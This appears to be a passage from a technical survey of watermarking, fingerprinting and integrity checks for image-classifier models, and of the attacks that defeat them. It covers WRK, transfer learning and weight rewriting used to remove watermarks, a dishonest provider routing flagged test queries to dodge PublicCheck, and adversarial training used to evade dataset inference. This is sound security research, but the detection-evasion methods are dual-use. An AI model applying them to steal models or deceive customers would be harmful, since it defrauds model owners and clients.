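A customer may also want to check that a cloud service is running the model it promised, not a cheaper or tampered version. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) designed test queries for this purpose in *PublicCheck*. Like the thief, a dishonest provider holds the model file and wants to recognise the tests.

PublicCheck uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. It changes the code of a real image just enough to bring the rebuilt image close to the point where the model's answer flips, then discards results that don't look natural. Changes to the model tend to move that point, so a single different answer shows that somebody has altered the model. Five test images were enough to detect every altered model in the main experiments, which covered three kinds of planted backdoor and a form of compression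 that removes weights.

Wang and colleagues then assumed two kinds of leak. One gave the provider up to 2,000 test images per class with their expected answers. The other gave it the data used for the autoencoder, which was 20% of the training data.

| What leaked | What the provider tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test images and data | Flagging images that the autoencoder rebuilt badly | Catching 90% of tests meant flagging about 50% of ordinary images |
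| Test images and data | Training a classifier to spot tests | 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
| Test images and data | Training the altered model to answer the leaked tests correctly | It passed under 2% of new tests |
| Data only | Training its own image generator, with a discriminator | About 50% accuracy |
| Data only | Making 2,000 imitation tests and training the altered model on them | It passed under 1% of tests |

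The training attack in the third row got past more than 80% of the tests from an earlier method, Sensitive Samples, when 1,000 of those tests had leaked.

The first row is more worrying than Wang and colleagues suggest. They argue that the provider must give up because treating so many ordinary queries as tests would ruin the service, but a false alarm need not harm the customer. A detector that catches 90% of tests and flags 50% of ordinary images has an advantage of 0.40. A provider that wants to save money could send flagged queries to the genuine model and the rest to a compressed one. If the detector's errors are independent, the provider would catch all five tests about 59% of the time and still save money on half of its ordinary queries. A thief facing an ownership test cannot do this, because the stolen model's genuine answers are what reveal the theft.

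PublicCheck can't simply replace a watermark, because it tests integrity, and a model should fail an integrity test after even the slightest change. An ownership test has to recognise a copy after the thief has changed it. PublicCheck's queries can look ordinary partly because they only have to distinguish one particular model from altered versions of it.

### Marks in the weights

An owner can avoid sending triggers by putting the mark in the model's weights. The judge then has to inspect the suspect model's weights, so this works only if the thief can be made to hand them over. It also doesn't protect against extraction through queries, because the surrogate has its own weights, without the mark.

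Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *RIGA*, describe an early scheme by Uchida and colleagues that hides a string of bits in one layer. A secret matrix multiplies the layer's weights, and each result is read as 1 if positive and 0 if negative. During training, an extra penalty pushes these results towards the owner's chosen bits. Wang and Kerschbaum had already shown that this penalty changes the distribution of the layer's weights enough for an attacker to see the difference in a plot. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) adds that the weights' standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the mark. An attacker with the model file can therefore detect the mark and estimate its length without the secret matrix.

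RIGA trains the mark against a discriminator to hide these traces.

1. The owner trains many unmarked models for the same task, 500 in the experiments, and collects their weights.
2. A discriminator learns to tell those weights from the weights of the model that will carry the mark.
3. The owner updates the model to do its task, carry the mark and fool the discriminator, all at once. It minimises

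$$E_{\text{task}}+0.01\,E_{\text{mark}}+0.1\,E_{\text{detect}}$$

4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the discriminator can no longer separate the two groups.

The last term is large when the discriminator classifies the weights as marked. RIGA also replaces the secret matrix with a small secret network, the extractor. It trains the extractor to output the owner's message when given the marked weights, and random messages when given unmarked ones.

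Wang and Kerschbaum tested whether an attacker could detect a watermark by training a classifier on the weights of many marked and unmarked models. The attacker knew the training data, the architecture and which layer held the mark, but not the extractor. Without the discriminator, the classifier identified marked models with more than 90% accuracy for all three schemes tested. With the discriminator, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 0.2.

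One of those schemes, *DeepSigns* (2018), was meant to preserve the natural distribution of the weights. It disturbed them less than the other schemes did, but the classifier still found a pattern. Matching one or two statistics is therefore weak evidence that a mark is hidden. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) reports nearly equal spreads for marked and unmarked weights (1.3252 and 1.3205), but a trained classifier is a harder test than comparing spreads.

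Watermarks in the weights come closer than triggers to being both unusual and ordinary, because the weights can look normal to everyone except the holder of the extractor, and the thief's service never has to respond to a revealing query. But they require considerable computation. *DICTION* (2022) points out that RIGA has to train three networks together, which can be hard for very deep models, and that a single ResNet-50 takes about 14 days to train on an older graphics card. At that rate, training 500 unmarked models on one card would take 19 years.

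A thief may not need to find the mark to make it unreadable. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023), the attacker changes the network's structure without affecting its performance, so the weights no longer fit the input of RIGA's extractor and the owner can't read the mark.

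## Do watermarks built to survive copying also survive deliberate removal?

Extraction easily loses an ordinary trigger mark, because the thief never sends the triggers.

Suppose, for example, that a model with two inputs outputs *ax*<sub>1</sub> + *bx*<sub>2</sub>, where *x*<sub>2</sub> is zero for ordinary inputs and *x*<sub>1</sub> is zero for triggers. The watermark is then stored entirely in *b*. A thief who sends only ordinary inputs can learn *a* but not *b*, no matter how many they send.

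Real networks represent triggers and ordinary images in overlapping ways. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures this overlap by averaging a network's internal representations of each group and computing the cosine similarity of the two averages at each layer. The similarity is 0 if the averages are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same way. When the lowest similarity across the layers was below about 0.3, much less of the watermark carried over to the copied model.

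Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, measured how much of an early watermark called Content is lost in copying. Content stamps a fixed pattern on ordinary images, called triggers, and gives them all the same secret label. The match rate is the share of triggers for which a model returns that label. It was 100% for the owner's CIFAR-10 model. For a copy made with Knockoff Nets, it was 1.2% when the owner's service returned full scores and 0% when it returned only labels.

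### Marking the answers

*DAWN* avoids the problem by choosing the triggers from the thief's own queries. The service gives wrong answers to a few of them, and a surrogate trained on the answers memorises the mistakes.

1. For each query, the service computes a keyed hash, a 256-bit number that nobody can predict without the secret key.
2. If the first half of the number falls below a cut-off, the service alters the answer. The cut-off determines what fraction of queries this affects.
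3. The second half of the number determines how the service shuffles the highest scores, which puts a wrong class on top.
4. The altered queries and answers become the trigger set for that client, so a match also identifies whose queries trained the surrogate.

If the service gives wrong answers to 0.5% of queries, a thief who sends 50,000 photographs receives about 250 wrong answers. Szyller and colleagues kept the rate below this and reported that the service lost between 0.03% and 0.5% of its accuracy. The owner doesn't have to recognise the thief, because every client gets wrong answers at the same rate, but this may be hard to defend to customers of a medical service.

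The scheme assumes that the thief has no expectations about any particular answer and accepts whatever the service returns. A thief who knows the method could instead send two nearly identical images and discard both if the answers differ, because changing one pixel changes the hash completely. To prevent this, the service returns the same label for images that the model represents similarly.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, got around that protection with larger changes. Their attacker sends several cropped or flipped versions of each photograph and trains on the average answer. If one version triggers a wrong answer, the others probably don't. This was the only attack in their collection that removed DAWN's mark on CIFAR-10.

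*Neural Honeytrace* also marks the answers without retraining the owner's model. It changes each answer according to how closely the query resembles a trigger, so the answers to ordinary queries carry small pieces of the mark.

### Tying the mark to the main task

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense Against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) also proposed a way to plant the mark during training so that the model is hard to copy without it. The owner takes images from one class, adds a secret pattern and labels them as a second, similar class. Training then pushes the network to represent the marked images and the ordinary images of the second class in the same way, so that both use the same parts of the network.

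The owner minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\kappa\sum_{l}S_l$$

where the first term is the usual training error, κ sets the strength of the entanglement, and *S<sub>l</sub>* is the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer *l*:

$$S=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;g_j=g_i}e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the network's representation of image *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>* indicates whether the image is marked or ordinary. The temperature *T* controls how much distant images count. The fraction is close to 1 when an image's near neighbours all belong to its own group, which makes *S* close to 0. *S* grows as the groups mix, so the minus sign in the training objective rewards mixing.

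For example, suppose each representation is a single number and *T* = 1. If the marked images lie at 0 and 1 and the ordinary ones at 5 and 6, *S* is practically zero. If the marked images lie at 0 and 2 and the ordinary ones at 1 and 3, *S* is about 3.4.

*MEA-Defender* (2024) aims for the same overlap through its choice of triggers. Each trigger is labelled as one class but combines training images from two others, so its parts resemble the inputs in a thief's queries.

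Published measurements of how well these marks survive copying differ widely. Xiao and colleagues found match rates of 99.7% for entangled watermarks and 99.2% for MEA-Defender in copies of CIFAR-10 models. Mei and colleagues tested entangled watermarks on the same dataset and type of network, but found match rates of only 15.0% when the thief received full scores and 0.6% when the thief received labels. The two groups used different extraction attacks and may have used different watermark settings. Mei and colleagues left MEA-Defender out of their comparison because they couldn't establish a reliable baseline. The MEA-Defender paper reports match rates of 84.40% and 71.05% for the same conditions, and Mei and colleagues got even lower rates with the published code.

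Entanglement also reduces a model's accuracy. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model was 93.6% accurate, compared with 92.0% for a model with an entangled watermark and 85.9% for one with MEA-Defender.

### The tests of 2021

Until 2021, designers mostly tested their own watermarks against a few attacks they chose. Two groups then ran broad comparisons, each covering 11 schemes.

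Lukas and colleagues tested eight schemes that a judge can check by querying the model and three that store the mark in the weights. They gathered removal attacks from the literature, added some of their own, and ran them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their attacker knows which scheme the owner uses and the model's architecture, but not the key or the scheme's settings. For most schemes the attacker also has the model file, though some attacks need only queries. Attackers who modify the file have a third of the training images, and those who train a new copy have all of them.

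The owner chooses the settings that best resist the strongest attack, and the attacker then chooses the attack and settings that work best against them, so a scheme can't fail just because it was badly configured. An attack succeeds if the match rate falls below a threshold and the copy loses no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy. Lukas and colleagues set each threshold by testing 100 random keys on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models, allowing a 5% chance of a false accusation. For the abstract images of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 15%, so the attacker had to reduce the match rate almost to the level of an innocent model.

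No scheme was robust against every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. On ImageNet, they lowered it by 3 points for entangled watermarks and by at most 2 for the other schemes. No single attack removed every watermark, but combinations of attacks did.

The most effective attack was transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a network trained on other photographs and continues training it on the owner's answers. It removed almost all the marks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and took about 40% of the time needed to train a model from scratch for CIFAR-10 and 25% for ImageNet. Entangled watermarks, which survived when the thief trained a new network from random weights, did not survive transfer learning. However, the thief needs about 5,000 suitable images for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet.

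*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 trigger-set schemes on five datasets, for a total of 55 marked models. The attacker has stolen the model file and holds half of the test images, but has no training data or triggers. A non-adaptive attacker knows only that the model carries a mark, while an adaptive attacker also knows how the scheme makes its triggers and uses this to imitate them.

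1. The attacker collects raw material like the owner's, such as abstract images from the web.
2. For each class, the attacker trains an autoencoder to turn this material into images that resemble the scheme's triggers and that the stolen model assigns to that class. This takes 3 to 12 minutes per class.
3. The attacker gives the results random other labels and includes them when retraining the stolen model or training a new copy.

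The second step minimises

$$L_{\text{ae}}(x,x')+\lambda\,L_f\bigl(y_t,f(x')\bigr)$$

where *x* is the raw image and *x*′ the autoencoder's output. The first term keeps the output similar to a real trigger, and the second is small when the stolen model *f* assigns it to the target class *y<sub>t</sub>*.

Knowing the watermarking scheme greatly changed how well some removal attacks worked. One watermark adds a fixed mask of random noise to its triggers. On CIFAR-10, its match rate was 99.1% after plain retraining but 3.8% after retraining with imitation triggers. Using imitation triggers made the attack worse when the autoencoder produced poor imitations. Against the Content watermark on traffic signs, plain retraining reduced the match rate to 0.4%, while retraining with imitation triggers left it at 54%.

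Lee and colleagues conclude that their adaptive attacks break all 11 schemes with at most a 5% drop in accuracy, but this depends on the match rate the owner needs. Training a new copy with imitation triggers broke every scheme if the owner needs a match rate of 80%. If 10% is enough, the attack succeeded on 18 of the 55 models, hardly more than the 16 for an attacker without knowledge of the scheme.

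An 80% requirement is far too strict for a scheme with independent random labels. After the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the copy still matched 27% of the triggers in Adi and colleagues' watermark. If an innocent model matches each trigger with probability 0.1, it will match 27 or more out of 100 only about once in a million tests, so the judge would still rule that this model is a copy. Lukas and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against the early schemes because of the thresholds they used, although their attackers had more data.

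Entangled watermarks may also be unreliable before any attack. Using the published code, Lee and colleagues got a match rate in the owner's own model of 100% on handwritten digits but only 15.5% on CIFAR-10.

A thief may prefer to plant a second mark and claim the model. Lee and colleagues point out that a judge could ask both sides for a working version without any marks, which only the owner has. A thief who first removes the owner's mark avoids this dispute. In 21 of the 55 models, removing the mark before planting another left the thief's match rate at least 60 points above the owner's. The owner's dated commitment doesn't help then, because the model no longer responds to the owner's triggers.

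### Erasing marks from the weights

Lukas and colleagues also found a simple way to remove the mark that Uchida and colleagues store in a layer's weights. The owner reads this mark from the average of the layer's filters, the small grids of weights that scan an image. The attacker shifts every filter *W<sub>i</sub>* against that average:

$$W_i'=W_i-\lambda_1\overline{W}-\lambda_2A$$

The attack changes the average from *W̄* to (1 − λ<sub>1</sub>)*W̄* − λ<sub>2</sub>*A*, where *A* is random noise. If λ<sub>1</sub> = 1, only noise remains. Without noise, a larger λ<sub>1</sub> would reverse the sign of every bit. The shift damages the model, so the attacker retrains it afterwards. This attacker has to know how the owner reads the mark, but doesn't need the secret matrix.

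*DeepEclipse* (2024) needs less knowledge to remove marks from the weights. The attacker has the model file, but doesn't know which watermarking scheme the owner used and has no data. Without retraining, the attack rewrites layers so that they compute nearly the same function from different weights. Against several schemes, it made detection no better than random guessing while the model kept about the same accuracy. DeepEclipse matters mainly when someone has stolen the file, since a surrogate doesn't inherit these marks.

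### Scrambling the area around the mark

By 2025, entangled watermarks and MEA-Defender were the main candidates for surviving both extraction and removal. Most removal attacks came from research on backdoors and worked unevenly on these watermarks. Some attacks try to reconstruct the secret pattern, while others delete parts of the network that ordinary images don't use. Entanglement hinders deletion because the watermark and the main task use the same parts of the network.

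Xiao and colleagues designed their Watermark Removal attacK (WRK) around a feature these watermarks share. Each trigger is an ordinary image that has something added and is given a different label from the original, so the model must have a decision boundary between the two, where its answer changes. The attacker knows how triggers are generally made but not the specific pattern, labels or triggers. The attack also needs some correctly labelled images of the right kind, equal to 5% of the training set for CIFAR-10.

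1. The thief copies the owner's model through queries, and so has full access to the copy.
2. The thief alters some of the labelled images strongly, moving every pixel in the direction that most increases the copy's error.
3. Each altered image gets a random label. Training on these images scrambles the copy's answers in the area around ordinary images, where the triggers are likely to be.
4. The thief resets the last layer and retrains the copy on both sets of images.

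During the last step, the thief minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\langle\theta,\theta_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where θ contains the weights of the last layer. The second term is the inner product of the new and old weights, which is large when they point the same way, so training pushes the layer away from its old state.

On CIFAR-10 copies, WRK cut the match rate from 99.7% to 5.9% for entangled watermarks and from 99.2% to 4.8% for MEA-Defender, while lowering accuracy by less than 1 point in both cases. FST, an older method that also moves the last layer away from its old weights, removed these two marks about as well but lowered accuracy by about 2 points. WRK was more reliable across different marks. When applied directly to the owner's model, it reduced an entangled watermark's match rate to 8.8%, whereas FST left it at 23.6%.

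The MEA-Defender watermark may still give the owner some evidence of ownership after removal. Unmarked models matched only 1.0% of the triggers. In a test with 1,000 triggers, a cleaned copy would match about 48 and an unmarked model about 10. The judge could tell the two apart only if independent models never match as many as 4% or 5% by accident.

### A class made of unrelated images

Xiao and colleagues then designed the class-feature watermark, which lacks the boundary that WRK attacks. Its triggers are unaltered photographs of things outside the model's task, all given one label. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes and labels them all as the same CIFAR-10 class. Because the photographs are unaltered, no trigger lies near an original image with a different label.

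After planting the mark, the owner trains the model a little further with two additional terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task and mark}}-\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{similarity}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{spread}}$$

The similarity term trains the model to represent the triggers, on average, like ordinary images, so that the mark transfers to a copy. The spread term penalises distances between the triggers, especially in the directions where copying is likely to distort them. Adding these terms raised the match rate of a CIFAR-10 copy from 57% to 91%.

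The table compares the marks on CIFAR-10 copies. Blend is an older backdoor method that mixes a faint pattern into each image.

| Watermark | Match rate before WRK | Match rate after WRK | Copy's accuracy before | Copy's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 99.7% | 5.9% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 99.2% | 4.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| Blend | 39.4% | 2.8% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| Class-feature | 91.2% | 65.6% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

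Xiao and colleagues also noticed that WRK tends to move the triggers together. In one experiment, most of the triggers that left the secret label ended up in one other class. They therefore count answers in either class as matches, which raises the match rate after WRK to 79.3% on CIFAR-10. Unmarked models scored 12.0% by this count. The lowest result for a copy was 64.7%, on a 20-class version of CIFAR-100. They give a rule for predicting the second class. An owner should commit to that class before seeing the suspect model's answers, because choosing it afterwards would make a false accusation more likely.

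The usual binomial calculation can also understate the risk of false accusation, because it treats the triggers as independent. An innocent model may well give the same wrong answer to many photographs of the same kind of object. The mark for the 20-class model used 150 photographs of only four kinds of object. If an innocent model happened to put two of these kinds in the owner's chosen classes, it would match about half the triggers. Xiao and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing triggers that unmarked models scatter across classes, but five training runs can't establish a false-accusation rate such as one in a million.

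The class-feature watermark withstood WRK and nine older removal methods, but none of these attacks takes account of its design. In the adaptive tests, a thief planted a second mark of the same kind, and the original still had a match rate of at least 92.7%. Xiao and colleagues did not test a thief who tries to remove the mark by exploiting how it works. Such a thief could collect many unrelated photographs, give them random labels and retrain the copy on them, which would do to this mark roughly what WRK does to older watermarks.

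### A copy built on the thief's own features

*Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, presented by Luan, Tan and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes an attack that tries to avoid copying the watermark. The attacker sees only the service's top labels and doesn't know the watermark or the architecture of the owner's model.

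1. Before sending any queries, the thief trains an encoder on unlabelled photographs. The encoder learns to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar representations, and different photographs different ones.
2. The thief uses these representations to choose a varied set of queries. Starting from a set that is already spread out, the method repeatedly adds a random photograph and drops whichever one contributes least to the total distance between the others.
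3. The service labels the chosen photographs.
4. The thief keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a simple linear classifier on top of it.

The owner's answers never affect the encoder in this procedure. If the encoder represents a truck with a secret pattern much like any other truck, a linear classifier can hardly assign them different labels. The same limitation makes it hard for the copy to memorise scattered wrong answers like those DAWN returns, although DAWN was not one of the four schemes in the main comparison.

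For that comparison, the thief trained the encoder on ImageNet and queried the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

| Watermark | Owner's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Owner's match rate | Copy's match rate | Unmarked models' match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | 87.8% | 88.0% | 100% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| MAT | 87.9% | 84.2% | 100% | 44.5% | 45.4% |
| Entangled | 86.1% | 88.7% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
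| MEA-Defender | 86.1% | 87.5% | 100% | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Three of the four copies were more accurate than the originals, probably because the encoder had learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. The MAT copy matched 44.5% of triggers, but unmarked models match slightly more, so a match rate means little without a comparison. Luan and colleagues propose comparing a suspect model with both a marked and an unmarked model to see which it resembles more.

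Querying the whole training set gives the thief more data than the attack is supposed to need. With 10,000 queries, the copy of the margin-based model still reached 85% accuracy with a match rate below 10%. The attack isn't adaptive, because it makes no use of the owner's method. Its success against four different designs therefore suggests a general weakness in watermarks that depend on the copy learning its features from the original model's answers.

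### Rehearsing the theft

In June 2026, Mei and colleagues published a defence that trains the watermark to survive extraction. The owner plants an ordinary trigger watermark, then simulates a thief copying the model and adjusts the original until the copy carries the watermark too.

At each step, the simulated thief with weights θ<sub>*S*</sub> imitates the answers of the owner's model with weights θ<sub>*T*</sub>:

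$$\theta_S'=\theta_S-\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal L_{\text{copy}}(\theta_T,\theta_S)$$

The copying error is small when the two models give similar answers to ordinary images. The owner then gives the updated copy the triggers, measures its error on the secret labels, and changes the original model to reduce that error:

$$\theta_T\leftarrow\theta_T-\mu\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{mark}}(\theta_S')}{\partial\theta_T}+\alpha\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta_T)}{\partial\theta_T}\right)$$

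Because the owner's weights affect the copy only through the answers the copy is trained on, the first of the two derivatives shows how to change those answers so that a copy trained on them also learns the watermark. The second keeps the model good at its main task.

An earlier method, SSW, also used a simulated thief but adjusted the triggers in response. Adjusted triggers can also work on models that were not copied from the watermarked one, so SSW has to check them against unmarked models during training. T2S keeps its triggers fixed. By default, each trigger is an image from one class with a learned pattern added, labelled as another class.

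The table gives match rates for copies made with Knockoff Nets when the service returned only labels.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Entangled | 0.6% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| SSW, trained from scratch | 72.4% | 34.8% | 88.0% |
| T2S | 97.6% | 68.7% | 90.4% |

The owner's CIFAR-10 model lost about half a percentage point of accuracy, and unmarked models matched 0.3% of the triggers. The mark also survived in copies with quite different architectures, which matched at least 80% of the triggers.

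The attacker in these tests knows that the model carries a mark but not what form it takes. After copying the model, the attacker tries to remove the mark by extracting the copy a second time, storing its weights at lower precision or deleting small weights. None of these methods weakened the mark much without first seriously damaging the model. Training a smaller network on both the owner's answers and the true labels of the training images weakened the mark more, lowering the match rate to 74% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. A thief with some correctly labelled images could do the same.

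Mei and colleagues did not include WRK among their attacks on the stolen copies. It would be a revealing test because WRK was built to attack triggers like their default ones, which are ordinary images with an added pattern and a changed label. The attack by Luan and colleagues would test the assumption that a thief adjusts its whole network to imitate the owner's model, as the simulated thief does. The thief in Luan's attack learns its features elsewhere and leaves them fixed. The high match rates show that the mark survives copying, but they do not yet show that it survives a thief who knows how the owner planted it.

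### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Each of these designs has been attacked or may yet be, so it is unclear whether a durable watermark has to exist at all. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) partly answers this question with a theorem about classification tasks. In its somewhat different kind of watermark, the owner hands over a model and later sends a batch of ordinary-looking test inputs. A thief who has the model but little computing time can't answer them accurately, while someone who has spent enough time to train a model independently can. Wrong answers therefore indicate theft, whereas in a trigger-set test the evidence of theft is that the model returns the secret labels.

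Inputs that look ordinary and cause mistakes are also what adversarial attacks aim to produce, and this is the link to defences. In the theorem, a defence is a model that may reject a suspicious batch of inputs. It must accept ordinary batches, and it must make few mistakes on any batch it accepts. The theorem states that every classification task that an efficient algorithm can learn has at least one of the following:

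- a watermark of the kind just described
- a defence against adversarial inputs
- a transferable attack, meaning an efficient way to produce inputs that look ordinary and fool every efficient opponent, including one with enough time to train a model from scratch

The proof sets up a game between two players with limited computing time. Alice produces a model and a batch of inputs. Bob, who has less time, receives them and must either recognise that the batch isn't ordinary or answer it accurately. Alice wins if he does neither. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem guarantees that the game has a definite value if each player may choose a strategy at random.

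If that value favours Bob, he has a randomised strategy that works against every efficient Alice, which gives a defence. If it favours Alice, she has a way of producing inputs that defeats every Bob within the time limit. If someone with enough time to train a model could answer those inputs, they form a watermark, because they separate independent trainers from thieves. Otherwise, they form a transferable attack. The proof also shows that the players can carry out their random strategies efficiently, by approximating each one with a mixture of a small number of programs.

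The third possibility, a transferable attack, can't be left out, because the paper constructs a task that has one, using homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The paper also shows that any task with a transferable attack yields a basic cryptographic tool, so simple tasks can't have such an attack. Tasks with bounded VC dimension (a standard measure of how complicated the possible classifiers are) always have a defence.

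The theorem assumes that ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution and that the thief has much less computing time than the owner. It doesn't cover a thief who has enough computing time to train from scratch, though such a thief would have little reason to steal. It is also an existence result, so it doesn't determine which of the three exists for CIFAR-10 or give an owner a practical way to find a watermark, even if there is one.

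## Can an owner identify a copy without planting a mark, and without accusing the innocent?

An owner who planted no watermark can compare a suspect model with the original and look for similarities that two separate training runs would rarely produce. This method, called fingerprinting, does not reduce the model's accuracy and works for models already in use. But models trained separately for the same task also resemble each other, so the risk of a false accusation is higher than with a watermark that uses random secret labels.

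### Testing for the owner's training data

Every stolen model contains some information from the owner's training data, however the thief copied the model. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses this information as evidence of theft. Training pushes a classifier's decision boundaries away from its training examples, and a copy should inherit some of that extra distance.

They first show the effect in a linear classifier with two classes. Each of its *m* training images has some useful features and *D* features of pure noise, with variance σ<sup>2</sup>. The classifier's weights end up containing the sum of the noise from all the training images. A training image matches its own contribution to that sum, and a new image doesn't. On average, training images therefore lie further on the correct side of the boundary, by

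$$D\sigma^2$$

With *D* = 900 and *m* = 50,000, the gap is 900σ<sup>2</sup>, but individual images vary by about 6,700σ<sup>2</sup>. Someone guessing from one image whether it was in the training set would be right only 53% of the time. Averaging over all 50,000 images makes mistakes practically impossible.

For a real network, the test works as follows.

1. The owner takes some private training images and some public images, and measures how far each lies from the boundaries of the owner's own model.
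2. A small scoring network learns to tell the two groups apart from these distances.
3. The owner repeats the measurements on the suspect model. In the "Blind Walk" version, this means adding more and more noise in a random direction until the label changes, and doing so 30 times per image. It needs only the top label.
4. A one-sided *t*-test compares the average scores of the two groups. The verdict is either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

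Maini and colleagues report that they could detect most kinds of theft with at least 95% confidence using ten private images, and with more than 99% confidence using 50. The table shows their *p*-values for ten images. A *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the suspect model has no connection to the private data.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
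| The owner's own model | 10<sup>−42</sup> | 10<sup>−44</sup> |
| Stolen file, retrained a little | 10<sup>−27</sup> | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Surrogate trained on full scores | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−1</sup> |
| Surrogate trained on top labels | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−1</sup> |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 |

Extraction through queries was among the hardest kinds of theft to detect. On CIFAR-100, ten images were not enough to detect either surrogate, and detecting the one trained on full scores took about 40 images.

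### Innocent models trained on similar data

The independent CIFAR-10 model in that experiment was trained on the same public images that the owner used to train the scoring network. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, made the comparison fairer by splitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half, training the owner's model on one half and giving the other to an innocent developer.

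With ten private images, the innocent model's *p*-value was about 10<sup>−8</sup>, stronger evidence of theft than Maini and colleagues had found against real surrogates. On CIFAR-100, the *p*-value was about 10<sup>−2</sup>, still low enough for an accusation at the 5% level. Revealing more private images strengthened the false evidence of theft. Using a larger scoring network or training it on more varied data did not solve the problem.

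Szyller and colleagues also went back to the linear classifier and asked how often the test would accuse an innocent model if the owner reveals only *k* private images. The answer is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *D* = 900, *m* = 50,000 and ten images, this comes to 44%. The original proof of near-certain success corresponds to *k* = *m*, when the owner reveals the entire training set.

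This formula can't explain the experiment, because in the formula the error falls as the number of images grows. The innocent network had seen neither the private images nor the public ones. If both groups were random samples from one pool, the network's distances to them could not differ systematically. The gap probably comes from a difference between the two collections, which were CIFAR-10's official training and test images. An owner who set aside random images before training and used those for comparison should get fewer false positives. Szyller and colleagues did not test this and describe a reliable fix as an open problem.

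Even a perfect version of the test would only show that two models share data, which could happen if two companies bought the same data from the same vendor.

The test can also miss a real theft. Szyller and colleagues gave a thief the owner's whole training set, which should make the theft easy to detect. The thief used adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a version altered to fool the model. This makes the model resistant to small changes in any image, which hides the extra distance around the owner's images. The *p*-values rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the test was "inconclusive". The copy lost 6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Adding more noise during the test didn't help the owner.

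### Mistakes that only copies share

Another approach is to look for inputs on which the owner's model makes a characteristic mistake. Adversarial examples are a natural choice, but many of them also fool independent models. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) looks for "conferrable" ones, which fool the owner's model and its copies but nothing else. The owner trains several copies and several independent models, then searches for an altered image *x*′ that minimises, in outline,

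$$L_{\text{owner}}(x',y)+L_{\text{copies}}(x',y)-L_{\text{independent}}(x',y)$$

Each *L* is small when its models give *x*′ the wrong label *y*. The minus sign means that an image scores better when independent models don't mislabel it as *y*.

These fingerprints separated retrained CIFAR-10 copies from independent models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. They also passed the kind of query filter that Hitaj and Mancini had proposed thieves could use. But a copy trained from scratch with adversarial training did not carry the fingerprint. Transfer learning also removed it, provided the thief had CIFAR-10 images.

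Finding conferrable examples can require up to 30 extra models, and each example describes the decision boundary only near one image. For these reasons, Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use a single pattern *v* that changes the model's answer when added to almost any image. The owner computes *v* from their own model, then queries the suspect *f* with each of *n* images twice, once with the pattern and once without:

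$$\bigl[f(x_1),\,f(x_1+v),\,\dots,\,f(x_n),\,f(x_n+v)\bigr]$$

A network trained on known copies and known independent models turns this list into a similarity score. Peng and colleagues report more than 99.99% confidence from 20 such fingerprints.

Under one identification method, a model counts as stolen only if it learned from the owner's answers. A model trained separately on the same data is innocent by that definition, but dataset inference is designed to flag it. The two methods should therefore disagree about a model that a former employee builds from scratch using training data they took, so a judge would have to decide what counts as a copy before choosing a test.

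### Several measures and a vote

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Copy, Right?*, argue that no single fingerprint can cope with every kind of theft. Their system, DeepJudge, uses six measures of how far apart two models are. Two of them need only queries. The first, robustness distance, is the difference between the two models' accuracy on adversarial examples made for the owner's model:

$$\text{RobD}=\left|\text{accuracy of suspect}-\text{accuracy of owner's model}\right|$$

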